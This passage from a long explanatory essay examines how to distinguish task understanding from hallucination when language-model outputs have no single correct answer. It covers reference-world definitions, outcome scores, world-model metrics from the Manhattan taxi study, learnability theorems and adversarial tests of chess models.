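# Telling task understanding from hallucination when a language model's output has no single correct answer

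## What understanding and hallucination mean when there is no answer key

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers mostly test these models on questions with known answers and count the correct responses. But much of what people now ask of the models has no answer key. A model may play a game, run a story for human players or act as a government in a simulated crisis, and at most points several quite different outputs would be acceptable. This makes it hard to tell whether the model is following the situation or writing plausible text about a situation that does not exist. Researchers call plausible but false output hallucination, though they disagree about exactly what the word covers. They disagree even more about what it would take for a model to understand.

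An invented turn from a text adventure, a game in which the computer describes a place in words and the player types what to do, helps separate these questions. The player stands at the top of a dark cellar staircase and hears somebody humming below. The player is carrying only a rope, having left a brass lamp on its hook in the kitchen a few turns ago. Three models each write a next move. In the first, the player goes back to the kitchen to fetch the lamp. In the second, the player calls down the stairs and waits for a reply. In the third, the player lights the brass lamp and starts down the steps.

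Fetching the lamp and calling down are both good moves, and nothing in the game ranks one above the other. Going down by lamplight would also be a good move if the player had a lamp, but the player doesn't. The choice of move therefore has no single correct answer, but anyone with the game's record can check whether the claims behind a move are true.

Real models have made this mistake. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, ran language models through 25 classic text adventures and found that, as a game's history grew longer, the models often wrote as if they had picked up an item when they had not. In *Zork I*, models were wrong about which room they had dropped a matchbook in. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the study is more useful as an example of the error than as a measure of how common it is now.

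### Hallucination as a false claim about a reference world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) opens with an example in which a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone who studies factual questions would not, because it is true. They are judging the answer against different worlds, the one in the passage and the real one, so Liu and colleagues propose stating which world applies before judging an answer.

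They call it the reference world and write it as *W* = (*S*, *H*, *R*). *S* is the set of possible states, *H* is the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and *R* is the set of rules that determine which states can go with which histories. In the adventure, a state lists where every object and person is, and a history is the run of commands and replies so far. One rule is that players hold only what they have taken, so *R* excludes any pair in which the lamp is in the player's hand but the player never took it.

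The view function, *V*, picks out the part of the world the model has access to for a given input *x*. At the top of the stairs, this is the text the game has printed so far, which includes the lamp on its hook but not the cellar. A false claim can still count as a hallucination when the model had no way to look it up, as in another of the paper's examples, where a model with no document in view names the wrong winner of a Nobel Prize from memory.

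The conflict policy, *P*, determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Suppose the model keeps notes, and an old note reads "lamp: taken", while the game's inventory lists only a rope. Under a policy that puts the inventory above the notes, the player has no lamp. A human storyteller might instead let the latest narration override whatever came before. If that storyteller plays along and describes the lamplit steps, the player has a lamp.

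The last part is the truth function, *T*, which takes a single claim *c* and returns true, false or unknown, given the world, the policy and the input. To apply it, an evaluator splits the output *y* into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. The output hallucinates if and only if *T* returns false for at least one of them. In the lamplit move, "there are steps going down" and "the lamp is brass" are true, but "the player is holding the lamp" is false, so the output hallucinates.

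The player never typed "I am holding the lamp", but the action implies it. Liu and colleagues allow for implied claims, and give the example of a model that tries to click a "Submit" button on a web page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The attempt implies that the button exists. Inferring claims from actions still takes judgement. People who play text adventures often type "light lamp" just to see what happens, so the command alone commits them to very little. A player who types "I light the lamp I took from the kitchen" is clearly claiming to have taken the lamp. Liu and colleagues concede that whoever designs the test must choose how to extract claims.

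Under this definition, some bad moves are planning errors rather than hallucinations. Suppose a model notes that the player has no light, goes down anyway and falls into a pit. The model had an accurate picture of the game but planned poorly. Liu and colleagues distinguish another kind of failure, in which training or instructions have pushed a model towards confident answers even when it has signs of its own uncertainty.

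*Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) describes a run of *Zork I* in which Anthropic's model Claude dropped its lantern in a maze to mark the way, and later walked into a dark area without a light. Dropping the lantern was poor planning, but whether the later step was a hallucination depends on what the model wrote when it took it. The model made a false claim if it wrote that it would now use its lantern, but only a bad move if it just typed a direction.

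*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) instead defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, so "I don't know" never counts as one. Its audit found that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it this way, so no definition is standard. Confidence clearly matters, but "incorrect response" presupposes a correct response to compare with, and there is none in the case of the player on the stairs. We can still check each claim in that case against a reference world.

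### Claims that are neither true nor false

A weakness of the definition is that it counts only false claims as hallucinations, while many claims in fiction and forecasting have the truth value "unknown". For example, a model might write that the miller's missing daughter is humming in the cellar when the human storyteller running the adventure has not yet decided who it is. In a simulated crisis, a model might write that a blockade will make the other side back down within a week. The truth function returns "unknown" in both cases, so a model could write pages of such groundless claims without hallucinating under this definition. Liu and colleagues accept that hedged, probabilistic and unknown claims may need their own rules.

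Something hidden from the model is different from something nobody has settled. If a computer runs the adventure, its code already fixes who is in the cellar, so the model's guess is true or false even though the model lacks the evidence to determine which. Under the definition, a wrong guess is a hallucination and a lucky one is not, which seems wrong when both rest on the same lack of evidence. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests built on the definition, partly fixes this by including questions on which a definite answer counts as an error whenever the evidence is insufficient.

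That repair suits questions of fact, but a blanket ban on unsupported statements would be much too strict for stories. The annotation rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for descriptions of images, come close to such a ban. If a model calls a generic tropical beach "a beach in Thailand", annotators should mark a hallucination. Applied to fiction, that rule would prevent a storyteller from naming the beach. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) says more generally that additions that would be errors in a summary or a translation may be acceptable, or even required, in creative writing.

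Software also has trouble telling the difference. *Hallucination or Creativity* (2026) tried existing detectors on stories that retell scientific papers. One method mistook capitalised metaphors for invented entities. Another flagged content as made up even though the source paper plainly supported it.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classes statements about fictional places, drugs and words as neither true nor false, because they have no truth value in the real world. That is reasonable for a study of real-world facts, but it doesn't help with statements about a story, some of which are clearly true within the story and others clearly false.

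The philosopher David Lewis's 1978 account of what is true in a story works better here, and *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) uses it to define plot holes. Lewis considers all the imaginable worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. An unstated claim is true in the story if some of those worlds where it holds are closer to what readers believe about the real world than any where it fails. For example, dropped lamps fall in the adventure even though it never mentions this. A continuity error is then a statement whose opposite follows from the rest of the story and such background truths. The lamp that nobody picked up is a continuity error whether a computer or a human tells the story.

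Lewis's account settles some unknown claims but not all of them. For example, nothing readers believe about the real world determines who is humming in the cellar. When a claim remains unknown, we can ask whether the evidence supports the confidence with which the model states a forecast, or whether an invented detail fits what the story has already established. These questions are more useful than asking whether the claim is false.

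### Task understanding

A model can avoid false claims without understanding its task. If it typed "wait" on every turn, it would never say anything false about the lamp, but it would make no progress. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about the web page. A model that leaves a button out of its picture of the page, but recognises that it is unsure, can fail the task without hallucinating.

In an operational sense, a model understands a task when it acts and makes claims using rules and a state that match the task, so that it still succeeds when someone changes the task. For example, if the lamp is moved from the kitchen to the attic and the text mentions the move, a model that understands the task goes to the attic, while one that has memorised a published solution to the game still goes to the hook in the kitchen. If a new rule limits the lamp to ten turns of light, a model that works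 from the rules will save it for the cellar.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use arithmetic to draw the same contrast. A system that has learned a general method is competent at addition, even if no human adds that way, but one that looks up sums in a table of memorised examples is not, because it cannot solve a new sum. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* (Ananya, *Science News*) describes a test of GPT-4, now an old model, that switched addition from base ten to base nine. GPT-4 scored above chance on both but did far better in base ten. Its success carried over to base nine only in part, and most results of this kind are matters of degree.

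Several philosophers and scientists have proposed notions close to this one. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that a system understands some property of a target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to the target and supports reliable prediction. Predicting correctly through luck or memorisation does not count as understanding. Freeborn refrains from applying the account to language models, for which he separates two questions: whether a model understands language, and whether that gives it an understanding of the world the language describes. Task understanding concerns the second question, with the world limited to a single task. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately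 across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have.

The operational definition does not settle whether a model has experiences, whether words can mean anything to a system that has only encountered text, or whether understanding must work as it does in people. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, surveyed a heated argument over whether language models understand language in any humanlike sense, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still finds no agreed, rigorous definition of understanding. Someone who thinks that no machine understands anything can still agree that one model keeps track of the lamp and another does not.

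In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that we can't drop the word "understanding" and ask only whether a model's outputs are good. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case needs to know whether it rests on the structure of the disease or on surface cues. They argue that any vocabulary precise enough to draw that distinction brings back the concept of understanding under another name. But they also find the concept hard to apply to a language model, because many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel to produce a single output. In people, skill at one part of a subject is decent evidence of skill at the rest, but in a language model it is much weaker evidence. A model might track an inventory perfectly and still map its surroundings very badly, so it is safer to credit it with understanding particular parts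 of a task than the whole task.

### Performance and competence

To say that a model understands a task is to make a claim about how it produces its outputs, but an evaluator usually sees only the outputs. Cognitive scientists describe this gap with the terms "performance" and "competence", which go back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. For machines, Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

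Performance can overstate competence, as when a student cheats, or understate it, as when a student who knows the material panics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the result of a single test is not enough to show whether a capacity is present. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found both kinds of gap on one set of puzzles.

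According to Millière and Rathkopf, people who study language models worry a lot about models that pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure, and too little about models that have the ability but fail for other reasons. They cite a grammar experiment by Hu and Frank. Models often did worse when asked which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English than when the experimenters compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. The question also required an explicit judgement about grammar, which has little to do with sensitivity to grammar. Similarly, in a text adventure, a model might have the lamp's location right but lose the turn because it phrased the command in a way the game does not accept.

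The distinction between performance and competence is harder to apply to open-ended tasks, because judging performance requires a standard of success. The points in an adventure game provide at least a rough standard. For a story or a simulated crisis, people may not agree on a standard, and then they can't be sure how well the model performed, let alone how competent it is.

### Three grades of task

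An evaluator can check more when more of the reference world is recorded. Open-ended tasks fall into three grades by how much of it is recorded.

Chess is fully checkable because the rules are explicit, the position is on record, and a program can work out whether a claim about the pieces or the legal moves is true. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that claims White can capture the black queen in one move when a pawn stands in the way. Many positions allow several good moves, so there may be no single correct choice even though the claims used to justify it can be checked. Claims in a text adventure run by a computer can also be checked, at least those about objects and places.

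Social deduction games are partly checkable. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them by talking and voting. Software can record every role, vote and message, so a claim like "Anna voted against me yesterday" can be checked. The record doesn't determine whether a player should accuse Anna today, because the accusation's success depends on how the others react. Lying is also part of the game. Taken literally, the reference-world definition would count a werewolf's "I am a villager" as a hallucination, because the claim is false and stated openly. But the lie may be the werewolf's best move, and a model can tell it even when its picture of the game is accurate. An evaluator therefore has to separate what a player says to deceive others from what the player takes to be true.

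In a crisis simulation, nobody can check whether a blockade would have worked, because the crisis never happened. In storytelling, no ending is the correct one. But part of the reference world is still fixed. If the briefing gives a country two aircraft carriers and a model sends out three, the model has made a false claim. For open domains in general, Liu and colleagues recommend fixing a bounded reference source, like this briefing, and judging consistency with it, not absolute truth. In a simulated crisis, that source covers the forces, the map and the earlier turns. It does not cover how a frightened government would respond to a blockade, which is what the people who run such simulations most want to know.

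## Why accuracy and win rates are weak evidence of understanding

When nobody can write an answer key, evaluators tend to count how often a model picks the same move as an expert, how often its moves are legal, and how often it wins. Win rates, completion rates and downstream accuracy (the share of outputs that match an expected answer or reach an expected result) are outcome scores, which measure how a task ended.

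A model that misunderstands the task can still have high accuracy or a high win rate, because luck and weak opponents produce wins and legal moves are often easy to guess. A model that understands the task can score low, because answer keys leave out good alternatives and models can fail for reasons that have little to do with understanding.

### Good moves that the answer key leaves out

Suppose five moves in a position are equally good, experts play the most popular one half the time, and the answer key lists the move one expert played. A perfect player who picks among the five at random matches the key 20% of the time. A model that has memorised popular moves matches it 50% of the time, even if it cannot tell a winning position from a lost one. A model that plays the popular move on half its turns and blunders on the rest matches it 25% of the time, which is still more often than the perfect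 player.

People who build agents to operate computers constantly face this problem, because most tasks on a screen can be done in several ways. *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes a case with three possible actions, of which one was demonstrated by a human, another is also valid, and the third is invalid. Matching credits only the demonstrated action. Two agents that each choose it 60% of the time get the same score, even if one chooses the valid alternative the rest of the time and the other chooses the invalid action. Training an agent to raise this score also teaches it to copy the demonstration and neglect alternatives it may need when something goes wrong. According to *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025), human checkers often score agents higher than path matching does.

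The obvious fix is to accept every good answer. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), a study of chess puzzles, counts a move as correct if it matches the published solution or if Stockfish, a strong chess program, evaluates it as improving the position. The benchmark in *OpenCUA* (2025) accepts several hand-written actions for each step, and its scores correlate strongly with success on live tasks.

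Accepting more answers also makes guessing easier. If a position has thirty legal moves, a random guess matches a single reference move one time in thirty, but matches one of five accepted moves one time in six. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that one small model found a best move in 62.1% of positions that had only one, and in 86.9% of positions that had two or more. Those figures are not corrected for chance, so some of the gap may be luck. Accepting several answers also requires a list of the good ones. A chess engine can produce that list for chess, but nothing can produce it for a story or a simulated crisis.

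### What a win is worth

Counting wins avoids the problem of the answer key, because a game rewards any route to victory. But shallow players win too. Suppose we think it is as likely as not that a model understands a game. Against a given opponent, a player that understands the game would win 80% of the time, and a shallow player with a few good habits would win 60%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model understands the game after one win is

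(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57.

The win raises the probability that the model understands the task from 50% to 57%. If the games are independent, eight wins in ten raise it to 71%, and eighty in a hundred raise it above 99.9%.

However, the hundred games only rule out a shallow player who wins 60% of the time. If some other set of habits also wins 80% against this opponent, the record fits both explanations equally well. More games under the same rules won't tell them apart, but changing the rules might. If the player that understands still wins 70% of games under a new rule, while the shallow player drops to 20%, a single win raises the probability that the player understands the game from 50% to 78%.

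How well a player can do by habit alone depends on the opponent and on how forgiving the rules are. Someone wandering at random will eventually get out of a maze that has no time limit and no traps. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) found that only 5 of 13 papers on chess-playing language models estimated playing strength, and that their ratings cannot be fairly compared because they come from different opponents and methods. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) rates each model on 32 games against eight engines. Over that many games, chance alone can move the rating of a player who scores about half by roughly 125 points either way, ignoring draws. The paper's gap of more than 600 points between its own model and one rival is therefore convincing, but a gap of 50 could easily be due to chance. In games played through conversation, a player can also win while saying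 false things, so QUACK, covered two sections later, compares win rates with false statements.

### Legal moves from a model that tracks nothing

Another common test is whether a model's next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) uses a variant of Connect-4 to show that a high score on this test can be weak evidence of understanding. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each of which holds up to *n* disks, and they play until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to drop a disk into a full column. When *n* is 1,000, a model that picks a column at random each turn, regardless of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

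That figure is right. Each column can hold 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of boards with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, and every move is legal on those boards. But the figure depends on the board being unusually tall. With the usual six rows, only (6/7)⁷ of boards, about 34%, have no full column, although a random move is still legal about 86% of the time on average. Another of the paper's figures cannot be right, though the argument doesn't depend on it. Vafa and colleagues draw two boards and count about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves that fail to distinguish them, but seven columns allow only 7²⁹ sequences of that length, about 3.2 × 10²⁴.

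A model that allows exactly the legal next moves in every state has provably recovered the rules completely. A near-perfect score may not be informative, though, because the few states where the model errs can be the only ones where tracking the board matters.

Trained models show a similar gap. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds of 1,024 states where actions obey a rule, such as "right" always undoing "left". They withheld 5% of the transitions, all of which could be inferred from the rule and the other 95%. Models trained to predict each next state learned the transitions they saw but did no better than chance on the withheld ones, except in a trivial world where both actions did the same thing. When training hid the intermediate states, so that the models had to combine actions themselves, accuracy on the withheld transitions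 averaged 96% for three of the four non-trivial kinds of rule. So this kind of model could learn those rules, but accurate next-state prediction was not evidence that it had learned them.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it briefly to predict the forces on the planets. The forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law differed between slices of the data.

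### Testing whether a model tracks the state

The remedy in the 2024 paper starts from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about languages that a finite-state machine can recognise. In the smallest such machine for a language, any two distinct states differ in at least one continuation, a sequence of further moves that is valid from one state and invalid from the other. The shortest such continuation may be several moves long. For example, if column 3 has one free slot on one board and two on another, dropping one disk there is legal on both boards, but dropping two, one after the other, is legal only on the second.

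This suggests two checks. First, if two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. In a text adventure, for example, the player should have the same options after taking the rope and then the coins as after taking them in the reverse order. Second, if two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow some continuations after one that it rules out after the other. Neither check requires judging which move is best, so both are useful for tasks with many good moves. They do require complete rules, so they only suit tasks of the fully checkable grade.

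To turn the checks into scores, Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between two states as the set of shortest continuations that are valid from the first but not the second. A model's boundary between two sequences is the set of shortest continuations that it allows after the first but not the second.

- **Compression precision** uses pairs of sequences that reach the same state, where the true boundary is empty. A pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty too, and 0 if the model allows any continuation after one sequence but not the other.
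- **Distinction recall** uses pairs that reach different states. It is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the model allows after the first sequence and rules out after the second.
- **Distinction precision** uses the same pairs. It is the share of continuations in the model's boundary that really are valid from the first state and invalid from the second.

The random Connect-4 model treats every sequence alike, so it scores perfectly on compression and zero on distinction recall. A model that treated every sequence as a new state would get the opposite scores.

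### The taxi study

Vafa and colleagues then trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training example consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, one for each turn. The models never saw a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes through simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

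All three models did very well by ordinary measures. For new pairs of start and destination, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest. Nearly all their next turns were legal. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from a model's internal activity, identified the current intersection in more than 90% of examples. The results were very different on the new measures and in a test in which the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

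| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% of turns overridden | Valid routes, 75% overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

A 1% chance of a detour at each turn cut the shortest-route model's valid routes from 99% to 69%. A ride in this data has about 40 turns, so about one ride in three includes a detour. The share of valid routes fell by nearly that much, which suggests that the model failed to recover on most rides with even one detour.

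The researchers also drew the map that the models' routes implied. They kept the true intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The map for the random-walk model still contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers above other streets. These illegal turns are hallucinations by the reference-world definition, because heading north-west implies that a street goes that way. The researchers tested whether a few slips could explain the map's errors by randomly relabelling turns in correct routes at the same error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

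The same pattern appeared elsewhere. A model trained on Othello tournament games scored 0.00 on compression, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98, although the two had scored about equally on the older tests. GPT-4 solved all the seating puzzles it was given but scored only 0.21 on compression. The paper's claim that every language model scored below 40% on that measure is a mistake, since its own results include a score of 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B). All of these language models are now old.

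The measures also have a weakness. A model gives almost every move at least a small probability, so researchers must choose how probable a move has to be to count as allowed, and the scores depend on that choice. Vafa and colleagues set the threshold at 1%. At 10%, the random-walk model's compression score falls to 0.16. At one in a million, it rises to 0.99, but distinction recall drops to 0.11. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that such a threshold is ad hoc. No threshold made any of the taxi models look right on every measure, so the general finding still holds, but the individual scores are less reliable.

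Undertraining also caused some of the trouble. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary model then scored 0.65 on compression, and 85% of its routes stayed valid when three quarters of its turns were overridden. A model trained with a different objective scored only 0.32 on compression, yet 87% of its routes stayed valid. A model can therefore score poorly on compression and still produce mostly valid routes when its turns are overridden.

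### Failures that have other causes

A model can also fail at a task it understands, and not only when a game rejects a command's wording. It may misread a screenshot or lose an earlier observation when its memory fills up. Small faults add up over a long task. If one unreadable command ends the game, a model that always chooses well but garbles one command in a hundred has only about an even chance of getting through 70 turns. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its observations and carries out its actions, as later results from unfamiliar games illustrate.

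The taxi study turned out to be an example of this. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports an accurate map of Manhattan inside the random-walk model. The researchers could read off almost every intersection, and with a further probe they recovered the correct next intersection for 89% of the legal moves they tested. The model also used this map. When they changed its internal position to an intersection next to the destination, it usually took the correct turn for the new position.

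According to Beckmann and colleagues, most of the illegal turns happened because the model lost track of which intersection it was at. On long rides that were still far from their destination, its internal signal for the current intersection weakened and signals for other intersections interfered, so it could make a turn that would have been legal somewhere else. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The relabelling check misled the original researchers because random relabelling imitates random errors, and these errors were systematic.

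Their results also cast doubt on the compression measure. Across 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, the model's internal position was correct for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. In those 94 pairs, the model failed later, when the continuation became difficult for it.

The original verdict still looks right for the two models trained on shortest routes. Using a stricter count than the original probe's, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other. The verdict looks wrong for the third model, which had the rules but sometimes tracked the state incorrectly. Under the operational definition of task understanding, that model has part of what the task requires, but counting illegal turns can't show which part is missing.

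### What a model can learn from examples

Soundness means never producing an invalid continuation of a valid sequence. In Balogh and Jelasity's notation, *W*(*s*) is the set of valid next moves after a sequence *s*, and *m*(*s*) is the model's move. The model is sound if *m*(*s*) belongs to *W*(*s*) for every valid *s* that has a valid next move. Completeness means being able to produce every valid continuation. A model that types "wait" on every turn is sound if waiting is always allowed, but far from complete.

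In 1967 Mark Gold studied a learner who must eventually identify an unknown language, meaning a set of strings, from a list of candidates. The learner sees only valid examples and gets no feedback. Gold proved that no method can succeed for every language in many simple families, including the languages that finite-state machines produce.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a proof using sets of integers. In a simplified version, the possible answers are "all integers" and, for every integer *a*, "all integers from *a* upwards". An adversary shows the learner 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "all integers from 0 upwards", since that would be correct if the numbers continued this way forever. The adversary then shows −1 and carries on upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on. The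 adversary eventually shows every integer, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner guesses wrong infinitely often.

The learner can easily produce a valid new example in this game by adding one to the largest number it has seen. The result belongs to every candidate set that fits the examples. The learner can do this forever without learning whether the set has a smallest member. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a similar general result, that for any countable list of infinite languages, a single method eventually produces only new, valid strings.

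*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method. At each step, the method keeps a chain of candidate languages that fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and produces a string from the smallest it has reached. Eventually the true language joins the chain permanently, and every language after it is a subset, so any string from those languages also belongs to the true language. Before that point, the method can produce strings that fit a plausible candidate but not the true language, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to hallucination. Afterwards, it may draw on an ever narrower part of the true language. They left open whether every successful method has to give up breadth like this, a question that *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) takes up.

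So even playing legally forever would not prove that a model had worked out the rules. But Gold showed only that no method is guaranteed to work for every language in such a family, and a particular model may still get a particular game exactly right. Balogh and Jelasity overstate this result when they write that a sound and complete model is impossible to learn from samples. A model that plays a game and is told "you can't go that way" also has feedback that Gold's learner lacked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive result has limits too. It puts no bound on how many examples a learner may need when the list is infinite, and it does not show that any real language model is sound.

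### The case for outcome scores

Performance is still evidence about understanding, however. If a model kept losing a game after evaluators had ruled out problems with its perception, memory and output format, nobody would say it understood the game. And success at a wide enough range of goals is strong evidence of understanding.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make the second point precise. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most *n* sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. Its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it falls short. They prove that anyone who can query the agent's choices can then work out how the world responds to actions. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate recovered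 from the agent is off by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an even chance (*P* = 0.5) and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and about 0.03 when *n* is 501. Such an agent must have a world model, in the sense that its behaviour encodes how actions change the state of the task. A second theorem shows that when an agent pursues only goals it must meet on its next step, even perfect behaviour gives no information about the probabilities. This fits the Connect-4 example, where good next moves revealed nothing about the board.

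The first theorem requires near-best success at many goals, each taking many steps, whereas a win rate in one game measures success at one goal. The theorem also assumes a finite world with fixed rules that the agent can see in full. This excludes Werewolf and most crises, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds that agents see only in part. The requirements may be looser in practice, since Richens and colleagues' experiments recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. An evaluator who wants outcome scores to count as evidence of understanding should therefore vary the goals and use goals that take many steps.

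Outcome scores also measure whether a model is useful, which measures of understanding don't. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) describes success on the eventual task as the most robust test of a world model, but one that reveals little about specific failures. The taxi models illustrate both points. Beckmann and colleagues compared the large random-walk model with a smaller one trained on the same kind of data, and could read nearly every intersection from both. The smaller model's map was no better, but its directions were more reliable. It successfully completed 77.5% of its rides under adversarial detours, compared with 63.1% for the larger model, because it lost track of its location less often.

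## Testing models on games whose rules are fully known

When a program contains the complete rules of a game, evaluators can ask a model where the pieces are, which moves are legal or what a move would change, and the program can mark every answer. Evaluators then don't have to infer what the model understands from whether it wins, and a model could lose every game and still get full marks. Because the program can compute the right answer for any position, evaluators can also choose positions that the model has almost certainly never seen.

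*Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses 10 million chess games to train models to give the complete state of the game after every move, including details that the arrangement of the pieces doesn't show. Every part of that answer can be marked exactly. The experiments below also use exact marking, but they differ in how they choose questions. Some use positions without screening them, some search for positions where the model fails, and some disguise the game.

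### An opponent that hunts for illegal replies

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models, one for each combination of six collections of games and four training methods. Each model has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny for a language model today. Three collections contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games that Stockfish played against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The standard training method, next-token prediction, rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, here part of a move such as "e2e4". A second method rewards it for spreading its probability evenly over all the legal options. The other two methods are the same as these, but also train the model to report the board position.

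In the test, the model plays black against an attacker that never breaks the rules. Before moving, the strongest attacker tries out each of its legal moves and finds the illegal reply to which the model would then give the highest probability. It plays the move that makes this probability largest. As before, *W*(*s*) is the set of legal moves after a sequence *s*. If *M*(*b* | *sa*) is the probability that the model gives to reply *b* after the attacker adds move *a*, the attacker's choice is

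*a*\* = arg max over *a* ∈ *W*(*s*) of [ max over *b* ∉ *W*(*sa*) of *M*(*b* | *sa*) ].

Suppose the attacker has two legal moves. The model's most likely illegal reply has a probability of 2% after the first move and 30% after the second. The attacker plays the second move even if doing so loses a queen. The model always plays its most probable reply, so the attack succeeds once an illegal reply becomes more probable than every legal one.

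Each model played from 1,000 openings taken from its own training games. These are the results for the model that learned from 10 million random games by next-token prediction:

| How the opponent chooses its legal moves | Games with any rule violation | Games with an illegal move | Games wrongly declared over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move the model finds most probable | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% |
| At random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% |
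| The move the model finds least probable | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% |
| The strongest attack | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% |

The rise from 17.2% to 97.2% includes more than illegal moves. About half of the violations under the strongest attack are cases where the model declared the game over too early, which also breaks the rules but is a different mistake. Illegal moves alone rise from 6.0% to 44.5%. The split is only approximate, because the two kinds of error add up to well below the total in the second and third rows.

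On ordinary test games, the same model makes a legal move 99.86% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would make an illegal move in about 6.5% of games of average length, close to the 6.0% in the first row. So the ordinary test gives a fair estimate of how the model does when games go the way it predicts. But it is little guide to how the model does in other positions, even though the rules of chess are the same there.

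A single illegal reply disproves soundness, and none of the 24 models was sound. Surviving an attack is much weaker evidence that a model is sound. The strongest attack on the next-token model trained on Lichess games succeeded in under 40% of games that began with familiar openings. When Balogh and Jelasity started the games with random legal moves instead, the success rate rose to 66.7% after ten random moves by each player and to 86.4% after thirty. They suspect that the model had looked fairly robust because it predicts good moves, which keep the game in familiar positions.

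Changing the training method didn't solve the problem. When the model trained on the 10 million random games learned to spread its probability over all legal moves, its games against the strongest attack lasted 81 moves on average instead of 52, counting each player's moves separately. But it still broke a rule in 99.2% of them.

It is harder to say what the models had failed to learn. Of the seven types of error that Balogh and Jelasity identify, only moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece clearly come from a false picture of the board. The most common errors included trying to move a piece that was blocked or had to stay where it was. A model could do that because it has the board or the rules wrong, or because it has lost track of earlier moves. Researchers also disagree about whether the board that a probe can read from such a model affects its moves at all,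 which a later section discusses.

### Do large models fail in the same way?

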